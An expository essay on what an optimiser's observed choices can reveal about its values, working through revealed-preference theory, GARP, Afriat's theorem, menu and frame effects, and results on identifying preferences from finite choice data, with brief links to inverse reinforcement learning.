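# What an optimiser's outputs can and cannot reveal about its values

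## What is being inferred, and from what?

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what an agent is after by watching what it does. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. Both fields want to know an agent's values largely to predict what it will do. A record of past behaviour covers only the conditions in which it was made, but a shopper will sooner or later face a tax she has never paid, and a language model will receive requests that no tester tried. An account of the agent's values seems to extend to some of these new cases. How far it extends depends on how tightly the record constrains it, and a record of excellent choices can fit many values that imply different choices in the next case.

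### The parts of the inference

An optimiser here means a system whose outputs score well on some criterion because a selection process picked them for that. The process can be the system's own deliberation or the training that produced it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a narrower definition, which covers only systems that search through possible outputs or plans and rank them by an objective represented inside the system. By that definition, a bottle cap that keeps water in the bottle is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They also hold that being an optimiser depends on internal structure, not input-output behaviour, which makes their definition awkward to start from when an observer has only outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses a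 looser definition that counts any algorithm that plausibly spends real computation on finding something that scores well. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points and resumes its course after a disturbance, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies. The definition used here excludes the ball, because no selection by score set its path, but includes an image classifier, because training selected its labels for accuracy.

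An output is anything the observer can record the system doing, such as making a choice, moving or producing text. The context is the conditions under which the system produces that output, including the available options, how the surroundings respond to actions (the dynamics), any instructions and information, and whatever happened beforehand. A counterfactual context is one in which nobody has observed the system but somebody wants to predict what it would do.

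An agent's output depends on its context, values, beliefs and way of choosing. Values have two standard mathematical forms. The simpler one starts from preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats as subjective comparisons of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that chooses by this function picks the available option with the highest utility. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters, so u(x) = x and u(x) = 2x + 3 describe the same preferences.

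For the many tasks that unfold over time, it is more convenient to use a reward function, which scores single steps of behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the dynamics determine the probability of each next state s′. The reward function R assigns a number to every transition (s, a, s′). The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of these rewards over a whole course of events, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t for some discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now, so the agent would prefer an immediate reward of 9. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the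 probability of each action, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. An observer who watched for long enough could hope to record the whole policy, but the reward function would still be a hypothesis about what lies behind it.

An agent's choices can depend on its beliefs as well as its values, because it chooses actions but values their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts picking one of two pieces of candy, which may need little more than a preference between them, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what one believes the choice will bring about. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) model an agent as picking the policy with the highest expected utility according to its world model, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions. This model may not match the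 real environment. They call an agent grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effect of every decision available there. The observer assumes that the agent is grounded. This assumption is plausible for a system trained for a long time in that environment, but it doesn't cover the agent's beliefs about other environments.

The way of choosing is whatever connects values and beliefs to a policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents it as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A perfect planner returns an optimal policy. A common model of an imperfect planner is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes an action exponentially less likely the further its value is below that of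 the best action. If an agent with this planner values numbers at face value and has a sharpness parameter of 1, it chooses 7 over 6 about 73% of the time.

Given an agent's values, beliefs, planner and context, we can calculate its behaviour. An observer has to do the reverse. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) describes the two directions as a pair of mappings, in which a planner maps the agent's parameters to observable behaviour and an inverse planner maps behaviour to the parameters that produced it. The inverse mapping works only under what the paper calls normative specifications, which are standards that the observer supplies. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the observer has to infer several unknowns from behaviour alone.

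To rationalise a set of observed choices is to describe them as the best ones under some utility function. This is too easy to be informative on its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has an objective in this sense, that of behaving like a bottle cap. It is therefore more useful to look for the compatible set, which contains all the values that fit the observed outputs equally well, given what the observer assumes about beliefs and planning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p and a reward function R are jointly compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Bellot and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent's world model. Their observer sees how much utility each decision yields, and the compatible set contains the world models the agent might have.

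The data and assumptions identify the agent's values if the compatible set has one member, and identify them only partially if it has more. This question is separate from how much data there is. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, distinguishes identification, which asks what one could recover from unlimited data free of sampling error, from estimation, which deals with the data one has. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of language models, where two systems with different hidden properties may behave identically under a given test regime. Running more tests of the same kind improves the estimate of their shared behaviour but does not help distinguish between them.

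### Two agents and a menu of numbers

For example, suppose an agent takes one number from a menu, and every number on the menu is 0 or greater. The *unbounded agent* has the utility function u(x) = x, so more is always better. The *peaked agent* has the same utility function up to 10, but above 10 it values x at 20 − x, so 11 is worth 9 to it and 15 is worth 5. Both agents see the numbers correctly and always take the option with the highest utility.

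Both agents choose the largest number from every menu whose numbers all lie between 0 and 10, so an observer could record a million such choices without learning which agent is which. Random errors in their choices wouldn't help, because the agents assign the same utility to each number up to 10 and would therefore make the same errors equally often. Menus that include numbers above 10 can distinguish them.

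| Menu | Unbounded agent takes | Peaked agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 7} | 7 | 7 |
| {8, 11} | 11 | 11 |
| {5, 15} | 15 | either |
| {8, 15} | 15 | 8 |
| {12, 15} | 15 | 12 |

The peaked agent in effect takes whichever number is closest to 10, so the two agents choose differently between two different numbers exactly when those numbers add up to more than 20. A menu can go outside the familiar range and still fail this test. Both agents take 11 from {8, 11}, for example. An observer who tried that menu and a few others like it would become more confident that the agent is unbounded, without having better grounds for thinking so.

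The compatible set also includes every other utility function that rises all the way from 0 to 10, whatever it does afterwards. It may level off, or fall sharply at 12 and recover at 40. This ambiguity remains even though the observer knows the planner, since both agents take the best option. A reward function can be deduced from an agent's planner and policy only where different rewards lead to different recorded behaviour, and on menus up to 10 these do not. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) therefore overgeneralises in claiming that anyone who knows an agent's planner and its policy can deduce its reward function.

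Hubinger and colleagues give a parallel case for a trained system. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and training rewards it for reaching a door. During training, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would send the agent to different places, so the blue door distinguishes between them as the 15 on the menu did.

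### Three aims

What the observer needs to know depends on the purpose of the inference. The easiest aim is to predict further behaviour in the same context, such as the next choice from a menu of numbers in the range 0 to 10. Any member of the compatible set is enough for this, and so is the rule "take the largest number", which doesn't mention values.

Predicting behaviour in a new context requires more. Skalse and colleagues state the requirement in a general form. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute, such as the agent's behaviour in another environment. The data suffice if all reward functions with the same f also have the same g. The observer can therefore tolerate ambiguity about R that doesn't affect g. In the number example, f gives the agent's choices from menus of numbers up to 10, so the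 data suffice if g is the choice from {4, 9} but not if it is the choice from {8, 15}.

Prediction can also be partial. Bellot and colleagues call an agent strongly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one. Their definitions concern uncertainty about the agent's world model, but they also apply to uncertainty about its values. For example, if one of the number-choosing agents is offered the menu {3, 8, 15}, it will not take 3, because every utility function in the compatible set ranks 8 above 3. The record doesn't determine which of the other two it will take. If 3 is the only dangerous option, this partial prediction is enough to establish that the agent's choice will be safe.

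Identifying what the agent values is harder still. Suppose that the numbers are labels on boxes of coins, and that a third agent wants as many coins as possible but believes that boxes labelled above 10 leak, so that the box marked 15 holds only 5. It takes the same box as the peaked agent from every menu. An observer who only wants to forecast choices from labelled boxes need not distinguish the two agents, but one who wants to know what the agent cares about must. Changing the context would help here, because opening the boxes to show their true contents would change the third agent's choices but not the peaked agent's. If the agents differ because of a fault in the planner, there may be no such test. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's policy perfectly, and so can learn nothing from further watching, and ask which planner and which reward function produced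 that policy. The question makes sense only if there is something left to learn once every choice can be predicted. Some economists would deny that there is, because they take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice. For them, the third aim amounts to pursuing the second across every possible context.

Economic policy has a similar gradation. Heckman distinguishes three problems: evaluating a past intervention in its own environment, forecasting its effect in another environment, and forecasting the effect of an intervention that has never been tried. The last two both require prediction in a new context, but they differ in how far that context is from the record. Heckman includes effects on well-being in all three problems, so the agents' own valuations are among the things the economist wants to know from the start.

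Three problems make these aims hard to achieve. First, several values can fit the same outputs, as those of the unbounded and peaked agents do on every menu up to 10. Second, values may depend on history, so two agents with the same options and information can choose differently because of what each met earlier, or in what order. Third, optimisation can change how outputs relate to values. A measure that tracks what an agent or its designer cares about may stop doing so once a system is selected for scoring well on it, as Goodhart's law describes.

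## What do consistent choices reveal about preferences?

Revealed preference began as an attempt to explain what people buy without referring to what they feel. The first neoclassical economists supposed that consumers maximise utility, by which they meant pleasure. By the 1930s that psychology had fallen out of favour, and many economists kept only the consumer's ranking of some goods above others. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson (1938) complained that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Once utility no longer described a feeling, it was circular to say that a consumer buys whatever has the highest utility, because the evidence that it has the highest utility is that she buys it.

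Samuelson's alternative was to start from postulates about purchases. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, says the original intention was to move consumer theory entirely away from subjective mental states, including preferences. Wong quotes a follow-up paper in which Samuelson claimed that his new starting point led to a theory with "all the elements of the previous analysis". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. This second aim reintroduces values, because the standard for whether she is better off is her own preferences.

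### The axioms

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, so (6, 2) means 6 units of the first good and 2 of the second. At prices (1, 2), this bundle costs 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10. If a consumer buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y. If y would have cost strictly less, x is *strictly* revealed preferred to y.

Samuelson's weak axiom concerns two bundles at a time. If a consumer buys x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, she never buys y when she can afford x. Suppose that at prices (1, 2) she buys (0, 5), which costs 10, although (5, 0) would have cost 5. At prices (2, 1) she buys (5, 0), which costs 10, although (0, 5) would have cost 5. Both times she could have bought the other bundle and spent the remaining 5 on more of both goods. If she always prefers more, the first purchase implies that she prefers (0,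 5) to (5, 0), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function that rises with both quantities fits the two purchases.

With more than two goods, a set of purchases can be inconsistent even if no two of them conflict. In the following record, a shopper has 20 to spend each week and buys 10 units of one drink.

| Week | Cost of 10 tea | Cost of 10 coffee | Cost of 10 cocoa | She buys |
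|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | tea |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | coffee |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | cocoa |

Suppose a shopper buys tea in a week when coffee is cheaper, coffee in a week when cocoa is cheaper, and cocoa in a week when tea is cheaper. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom, since she never buys coffee in a week when she could afford tea, and the same goes for the other pairs. But the three purchases form a cycle, and no ranking can put tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. Houthakker (1950), in *Revealed preference and the utility function*, introduced the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length. With only two goods, every record that satisfies the weak axiom also satisfies the strong one, a result that *Transitivity of preferences* credits to Rose (1958).

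The strong axiom is too strict for a consumer who is sometimes indifferent between bundles. If she has 8 to spend at prices (1, 1) and buys (3, 5) one week and (5, 3) the next, she violates it because she could afford each bundle when she bought the other, even though she may like them equally. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows for this. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it as the absence of any cycle in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and at least one of these preferences is strict. This shopper passes because the two bundles cost the same both weeks. The tea drinker and the consumer who bought (0, 5) and (5, 0) both fail.

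When a consumer's choices violate the strong axiom, she may have made a mistake, or her tastes may have changed between the two purchases. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) note in *Exact inference from finite market data* that the violation does not help to tell which. Sydney Afriat's cost-efficiency approach of 1973 can, however, measure how bad the violation is. It counts a bundle as worse than the one bought only if it would have cost less than some fraction of what the consumer spent. For the purchases of (0, 5) and (5, 0), the contradiction disappears only when that fraction falls to one half, so her behaviour fits stable preferences only if she is prepared to waste half her money.

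### Afriat's theorem

A consumer who maximises utility and prefers more to less will satisfy the axioms. Conversely, Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits the record.

The theorem needs an assumption about preferences, because without one every record is consistent. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function, under which the consumer is indifferent between all bundles, rationalises any purchases whatever. Afriat's theorem excludes it by requiring that preferences be locally non-satiated, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one. Write pᵗ for the prices and xᵗ for the bundle bought at observation t. Then, in the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following four statements are equivalent:

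1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of observations s and t, uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

In the inequalities, uᵗ is a candidate for the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λᵗ is the value of an extra unit of money at that time. The term pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more xˢ would have cost than xᵗ at the prices of observation t, and it is negative if xˢ was cheaper. So the utility of xˢ can exceed that of xᵗ by at most the value of the extra money needed to buy xˢ at t. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns u and λ, so a computer can quickly check whether a solution exists. In the purchases of (0, 5) and (5, 0), the bundle that the consumer passed over was 5 cheaper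 each time. The inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ − 5λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 5λ², where the raised numbers label the observations. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

When a solution exists, it supplies the utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all observations t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

At the bundle xᵗ, the expression for observation t equals uᵗ, and the inequalities ensure that no other expression is smaller, so U(xᵗ) = uᵗ. Any other bundle the consumer could have afforded at t costs no more than xᵗ at those prices, so its expression for observation t is at most uᵗ. Its utility is therefore also at most uᵗ, so no bundle she could have afforded has higher utility than the one she bought.

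This construction also shows that the theorem does little to identify the consumer's utility function. Suppose that at prices (1, 2) she buys (6, 2), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 6), spending 10 each time. Each bundle would have cost 14 when she bought the other, so the record satisfies GARP. The inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ + 4λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + 4λ², which have infinitely many solutions. Setting u¹ = u² = 0 and λ¹ = λ² = 1 gives a utility for a units of the first good and b of the second equal to the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10. Raising λ² to 3 gives the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 6a + 3b − 30. Both functions rationalise both purchases, although other affordable bundles tie with the ones she bought, which GARP permits. If she then has 100 to spend at prices (1, 1), her best bundle is (50, 50) under the first function and (0, 100) under the second. Swapping the two λs gives a third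 function that also fits her purchases, under which her best bundle is (100, 0).

The record doesn't even show which of the two bundles she prefers. When she bought either one, she couldn't afford the other, and the inequalities have solutions with u¹ greater than, less than and equal to u².

If any non-satiated preference fits a shopper's receipts, a concave utility function fits them too, because the first and fourth statements are equivalent. A concave function never curves upwards, so the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. An economist who fits such a function to the receipts can't take its concavity as evidence that the shopper likes variety, since no finite set of purchases of this kind could count against concavity. As a smaller caveat about the test itself, Dziewulski and colleagues report that a utility maximiser may violate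 GARP if every good comes only in whole units, since the money saved on a cheaper bundle may then be too little to buy anything.

The assumption that more is better plays the same role here as it would have with the menus of numbers in the previous section. There, it would have excluded the peaked agent, whose utility falls above 10, and the observer could have predicted every choice, since the agent would always pick the largest number on the menu. With two goods, the consumer has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and knowing that she likes both isn't enough to determine the rate at which she will trade them.

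In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared economic maximisation with physics, where it is useful to describe a ball on an inclined plane as if it rolled to minimise a certain integral. Afriat's function is at least this kind of description, since it correctly summarises the purchases. It is also useful for prediction, as the physicist's description is, to the extent that the functions that fit the purchases give similar predictions of the next one.

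### Predicting a purchase at new prices

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. Since many utility functions fit the consumer's past choices, the forecast is a set of bundles. To find this set, the observer takes each bundle she might buy at the new prices, adds it to the record as if she had bought it, and keeps it if the enlarged record still satisfies GARP. By Afriat's theorem, each bundle kept is the best choice under some utility function that also explains her past choices.

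Suppose the consumer who bought (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1) now has an income of 8 at prices (1, 1). If she spends it all, she buys some amount a of the first good and 8 − a of the second. Both earlier bundles now cost exactly 8, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. To avoid a cycle, her new bundle must not be strictly cheaper than the bundle she bought at either set of old prices. Each of those bundles cost 10, so the new one must cost at least 10 at both sets of prices. At prices (1, 2) it costs a + 2(8 − a) = 16 − a, which is at least 10 only if a is 6 or less. At prices (2, 1) it costs 2a + (8 − a) = 8 + a, which is at least 10 only if a is 2 or more. GARP therefore allows only bundles with 2 to 6 units of the first good. The two earlier purchases rule out half of the budget line, without any assumption about the form of her utility function except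 that she wants more.

If her income is 100, the same calculation rules out no bundle on the new budget line. Each would have cost at least 100 at either set of old prices, when she was spending 10. She therefore never turned any of them down, and choosing one now can't conflict with her earlier choices. The forecast ranges from 0 to 100 units of the first good, and the three utility functions above predict the middle and both ends of that range.

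| Income at prices (1, 1) | Units of the first good that GARP allows |
|---|---|
| less than 8 | any amount she can afford |
| 8 | 2 to 6 |
| 9 | 1 to 8 |
| 10 or more | any amount she can afford |

At an income of 7.90, shown in the first row, she can afford neither of her earlier bundles, so nothing she buys is revealed preferred to them and no cycle can form. This may be surprising, since 7.90 hardly seems a new situation. The restriction appears abruptly at 8, when she can afford both bundles, and is gone by 10. An observer who expects her to behave at 7.90 much as she would at 8 may well be right, but the observer is assuming that her demand changes smoothly with income, which is not part of GARP.

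In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the consumer is weakly predictable at an income of 8, where the observer can rule out some purchases. She is not weakly predictable at an income of 100, even though her behaviour is consistent and the measurements are exact.

Samuelson's question about welfare is sometimes easier to answer than the question of what the consumer will buy. With an income of 100 at prices (1, 1), she can afford either of her earlier bundles many times over. Given that she prefers more, she is better off than on both earlier occasions. The observer can be sure of this without knowing what she will buy, because it holds under every utility function that fits the record.

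Observations at other prices and incomes do narrow the forecast. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) combines revealed preference with statistical estimates of how purchases change with income at fixed prices, and obtains the tightest bounds that this information allows. In our example, suppose an economist estimates that with an income of 125 the consumer would buy (75, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 75) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 100 at prices (1, 1). The argument that gave 2 to 6 units at an income of 8 now gives 25 to 75 units at an income of 100. The bounds are now informative because the economist has estimated demand at incomes near 100, so they are only as reliable as those estimates.

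Kübler and colleagues point out that any fixed number of observations still leaves some pair of bundles unranked, even though the consumer strictly prefers one of them. They also show that if her preferences are suitably smooth, a growing record eventually ranks any given pair that she isn't indifferent between.

### Choices that depend on the menu

All of these results assume that the consumer ranks x against y in the same way whatever else is available. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that a reasonable person may not. In his example, a guest who is offered a fruit basket declines the last apple because taking it would be greedy, but takes an apple if there are two. This violates the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, although both options were available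 each time. Her choices still make sense, because she likes apples but also wants to be polite.

Other violations look less reasonable. In one example of the decoy effect, a shop sells a small soda for $3 and a large one for $5.10, then adds a medium one for $5. Few people want the medium, but it makes the large look like a bargain, so some customers who would have bought the small buy the large. In a record of choices from menus, the soda buyer and the guest look the same, because in both cases adding an option reverses the choice between two others. We find the guest more reasonable because we have a view about what each is trying to do. Sen concluded that nobody can judge choices to be consistent or inconsistent without such a view. This is awkward for the theory, which was designed to avoid talking about what people have in mind.

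The usual reply is that describing both options as "an apple" is a mistake. The guest turned down the last apple and later accepted an apple that left another in the basket. If these are different options, her choices no longer conflict, and she can have a stable ranking in which taking an apple while leaving another comes first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

The reply is persuasive in this case, but if an observer may redescribe options freely, no choice is ever inconsistent. The observer can include the whole menu in the description of every option, so that "nothing, from a basket of one" and "nothing, from a basket of two" are different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so choices from different menus can never contradict each other. Redescription also makes the choices of the consumer who bought (0, 5) and (5, 0) consistent. Perhaps she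 prefers "(0, 5) bought at prices (1, 2)" to "(5, 0) bought at prices (1, 2)", and has the opposite preference at prices (2, 1). If the record contains opposite choices from the same menu, adding the date to the description removes that conflict too.

If goods can be redescribed to fit any past choices, those choices no longer help predict new ones. The forecast at an income of 8 worked because (6, 2) and (2, 6) were on both the old budgets and the new one. If the bundles count as different goods at different prices, the new budget contains nothing that the consumer has ever accepted or refused, so GARP allows any choice on the budget line.

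Some redescriptions give testable predictions. Many menus have a last item, so if the guest is declining "the last one", she should also decline the last pear, and she should take an apple when there are three. If she takes the last apple next week in the same company, the description has failed. A description that mentions the entire menu or the date can't fail, because it never applies twice. An observer can therefore require that a description apply to new cases and predict her choices correctly. Several descriptions may still pass this test on the menus seen so far. The guest might be avoiding the last item or avoiding an empty basket, and these descriptions predict different choices when the host offers to refill the basket. The observer then has the same difficulty choosing between descriptions as choosing between utility functions.

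### Choice under frames

Another response is to leave the options as they are and record separately whatever else affected the choice. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein did this in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). They represent a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame consists of observable features of the situation that are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but may affect the decision, such as the order of items in a list or which option is the default. The same person may choose x from (A, f) and y from (A, g), even though the options are the same. For each set A, Salant and Rubinstein collect the options that she chooses under at least one frame, and they ask when these collections look like the choices of someone maximising a single preference.

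Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), used a similar framework to judge a person's welfare from such choices. Their ranking puts x above y if she never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the other options and the frame. Suppose an employer offers saving rates of 0%, 3% and 6% of salary. An employee keeps 3% or 6% if it is the default, but never chooses 0% when either of these is available. The ranking puts 3% and 6% above 0% but doesn't rank them against each other. Someone choosing on her behalf would know not to enrol her at 0%, but couldn't learn from her choices which of the other two rates is better for her.

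This ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic the choices. Suppose it put tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, and the person had to choose from a menu of all three. She couldn't choose coffee, because tea is available, or cocoa, because coffee is, or tea, because cocoa is. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three comparisons must be false. The argument assumes that the ranking takes account of what she would choose from that menu. The tea drinker's three purchases formed a cycle partly because she never had a week in which she could afford 10 units of all three drinks.

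The ranking is safer but covers fewer comparisons, and it is empty if each of a person's choices is reversed in some frame. Another purchase can tighten Varian's bounds, but once two options have appeared together, another frame can only preserve or remove their comparison. So a ranking that holds in every frame observed so far may still fail in the next. Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to set aside choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. This restores some comparisons but requires knowing what she believed.

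The observer also has to decide what counts as a frame. If the number of apples in the basket is only a frame, the guest chooses an apple under one frame and nothing under another, and the ranking doesn't determine which is better for her. If the number is part of what she is choosing, the same choices reveal complete, ordinary preferences.

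## Which assumptions let a finite record of choices determine the rest?

GARP left a consumer's purchase at an income of 100 completely open, because she had never turned down anything that expensive. Collecting more choices may not solve such problems. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) examines a simple setting in which an experimenter offers a subject one pair of options after another, and the subject picks one option from each pair. After every choice, the experimenter fits a preference that agrees with all the choices so far. Without further assumptions, the fitted preference may not approach the subject's actual preference as the record grows.

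### When more choices do not help

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the subject always prefers the larger number. The experimenter offers him pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of pairs, the smallest number she has tested is still above 0, say 0.01. She can then fit a utility function that equals x from 0.01 upwards but rises steeply to 2 as x falls from 0.01 to 0. This function is continuous and fits every choice, yet it ranks 0 above 1. Testing 0.001 would refute it, but not a similar function that starts to rise below 0.001.

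Suppose she had his choices from every pair of fractions between 0 and 1. A continuous preference that ranks 0 strictly above 1 must also rank every number close enough to 0 above every number close enough to 1. Those numbers include fractions, and he always chose the larger fraction, so no such preference fits his choices. Every false continuous preference conflicts with some choice in this infinite record, but at any finite stage, some of them conflict only with choices he hasn't yet made.

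The trouble also arises away from the ends of the range. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for any continuous preference over a box of options, the experimenter can fit all the subject's choices exactly at every stage while the fitted preferences converge to indifference among all options. Their construction divides the box into cells that shrink as the record grows, each small enough to contain at most one tested option. The fitted utility function has the correct value at the tested option, somewhere between 0 and 1, but elsewhere in the cell it rises to 2 and falls to −2.

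The limit is indifference because of the standard definition of convergence for preferences. Roughly, the limit ranks x at least as high as y if the fitted preferences keep ranking options ever closer to x at least as high as options ever closer to y. In the construction, every option has a neighbour with utility 2 and another with utility −2, so the limit ranks every option at least as high as every other. The fitted preferences themselves contain strong rankings, but these change so sharply between neighbouring options that they can't be used to predict how an untested option ranks, even one right next to a tested one.

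An infinite record of choices can determine the rest if it covers a dense set of options, meaning one with members arbitrarily close to every option. Two continuous preferences that agree on a dense set agree everywhere, provided that the options form one connected piece. If the options are instead the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the experimenter never offers the endpoints, the record doesn't determine whether a subject who prefers larger numbers finds 2 better than 1 or just as good.

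### Restricting the preferences

In both examples the tested options become dense and the preferences are continuous, but these conditions are not enough. Density is necessary because the experimenter could otherwise leave out a whole region, where an unrestricted preference could take any form. She must also eventually offer every pair of the options she uses. Continuity implies that a strict preference between two tested options also holds between options close enough to them, but the region where it holds may be arbitrarily small. With finitely many choices, she never knows whether an untested option is inside that region.

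Monotonicity solves this problem. A preference is monotone if it respects an order the experimenter knows beforehand, such as one that ranks a bundle higher if it has more of every good. Suppose the subject chooses (4.9, 2.9) over (3.1, 4.1). Any monotone preference that fits this choice must rank (5, 3) above (3, 4), because (5, 3) has more of both goods than the bundle he chose and (3, 4) has less of both than the bundle he refused. If he strictly prefers some x to some y, the experimenter will eventually offer him a bundle slightly worse than x and another slightly better than y, close enough that he still prefers the first. From then on, every monotone preference that fits his choices ranks x above y. Chambers and colleagues prove that any continuous, strictly monotone preferences fitted in this way converge to his own. This holds even if choosing one option shows only that he likes it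 at least as much as the other.

The observer needs a reason to believe that people's preferences follow the assumed order. People plausibly prefer more money to less, or the same money sooner. But when a city allocates school places by lottery, families choose among chances at different schools, and monotonicity would require them all to rank the schools the same way.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020), a later version of the same paper, uses a more general condition. A preference is *locally strict* if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. This excludes preferences that rank all the options in some region equally. Without this condition, total indifference would fit every record, as it did with purchases. If the experimenter eventually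 offers every pair from a dense set, any two different locally strict preferences will lead to different choices from at least one pair.

Local strictness is still not enough. Suppose the experimenter tests the subject who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1 on numbers throughout that range, but never on 0 itself. A utility function that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises to 1 at x = 1, fits all his choices once 1/k is below the smallest number tested. The preferences these functions represent are each locally strict, but as k grows they converge to a relation in which 0 is exactly as good as every other number, and that relation isn't locally strict. To exclude such sequences, the experimenter has to choose from a closed class of preferences, meaning one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

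The main theorem assumes that the experimenter's options become dense, that she eventually offers every pair of them, and that she takes her fitted preferences from a closed class of locally strict ones. The space of options must also meet some technical conditions, which ordinary spaces of bundles and lotteries do. If some member of the class fits the choices at every stage, the fitted preferences converge to a member of the class, and the limit is the same whichever fitting preferences she picks. The theorem doesn't assume that the subject has a preference in his head, but if a preference in the class did generate his choices, the fitted preferences converge to it.

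Expected-utility preferences over lotteries with a fixed set of prizes form a suitable class if we exclude total indifference. So do monotone preferences over bundles, if the class also includes certain relations in which indifference isn't transitive. These are needed because transitive preferences can converge to them. The experimenter doesn't have to guess the right theory of the subject's behaviour. If the subject discounts future rewards exponentially and the experimenter fits preferences from a wider class, the estimates still converge to a preference with exponential discounting.

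### Noisy choices

Real subjects make mistakes, so there may be no preference in the class that fits all their choices. In a second model, Chambers and colleagues draw the pairs at random and assume only that the subject chooses his preferred option from each pair more than half the time. His error rate can vary from pair to pair in ways the experimenter doesn't know. She picks the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest of his choices. This estimate converges in probability to his actual preference, provided the draws reach every region of the options and almost never produce a pair he is indifferent between.

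The assumption about errors excludes a subject who usually chooses wrongly between some kinds of options. If he takes the worse of two loans three times out of four because the fees are hard to find, the estimator will rank the worse loan above the better one. With more data of the same kind, it would make this mistake more reliably.

Convergence can also be slow. The same paper gives an upper bound on the number of choices needed for a given accuracy, provided the class of preferences isn't too rich. One example is expected-utility preferences over three prizes, where lotteries are drawn uniformly and the chance of choosing correctly always exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount. In this case, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Fewer choices may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

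### From preferences to utility functions

An observer needs only a person's preferences to predict their choices. Economists often also want a utility function, because in models of risky choice its shape describes the person's attitude to risk. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that an experimenter can infer the correct preferences but the wrong utility function.

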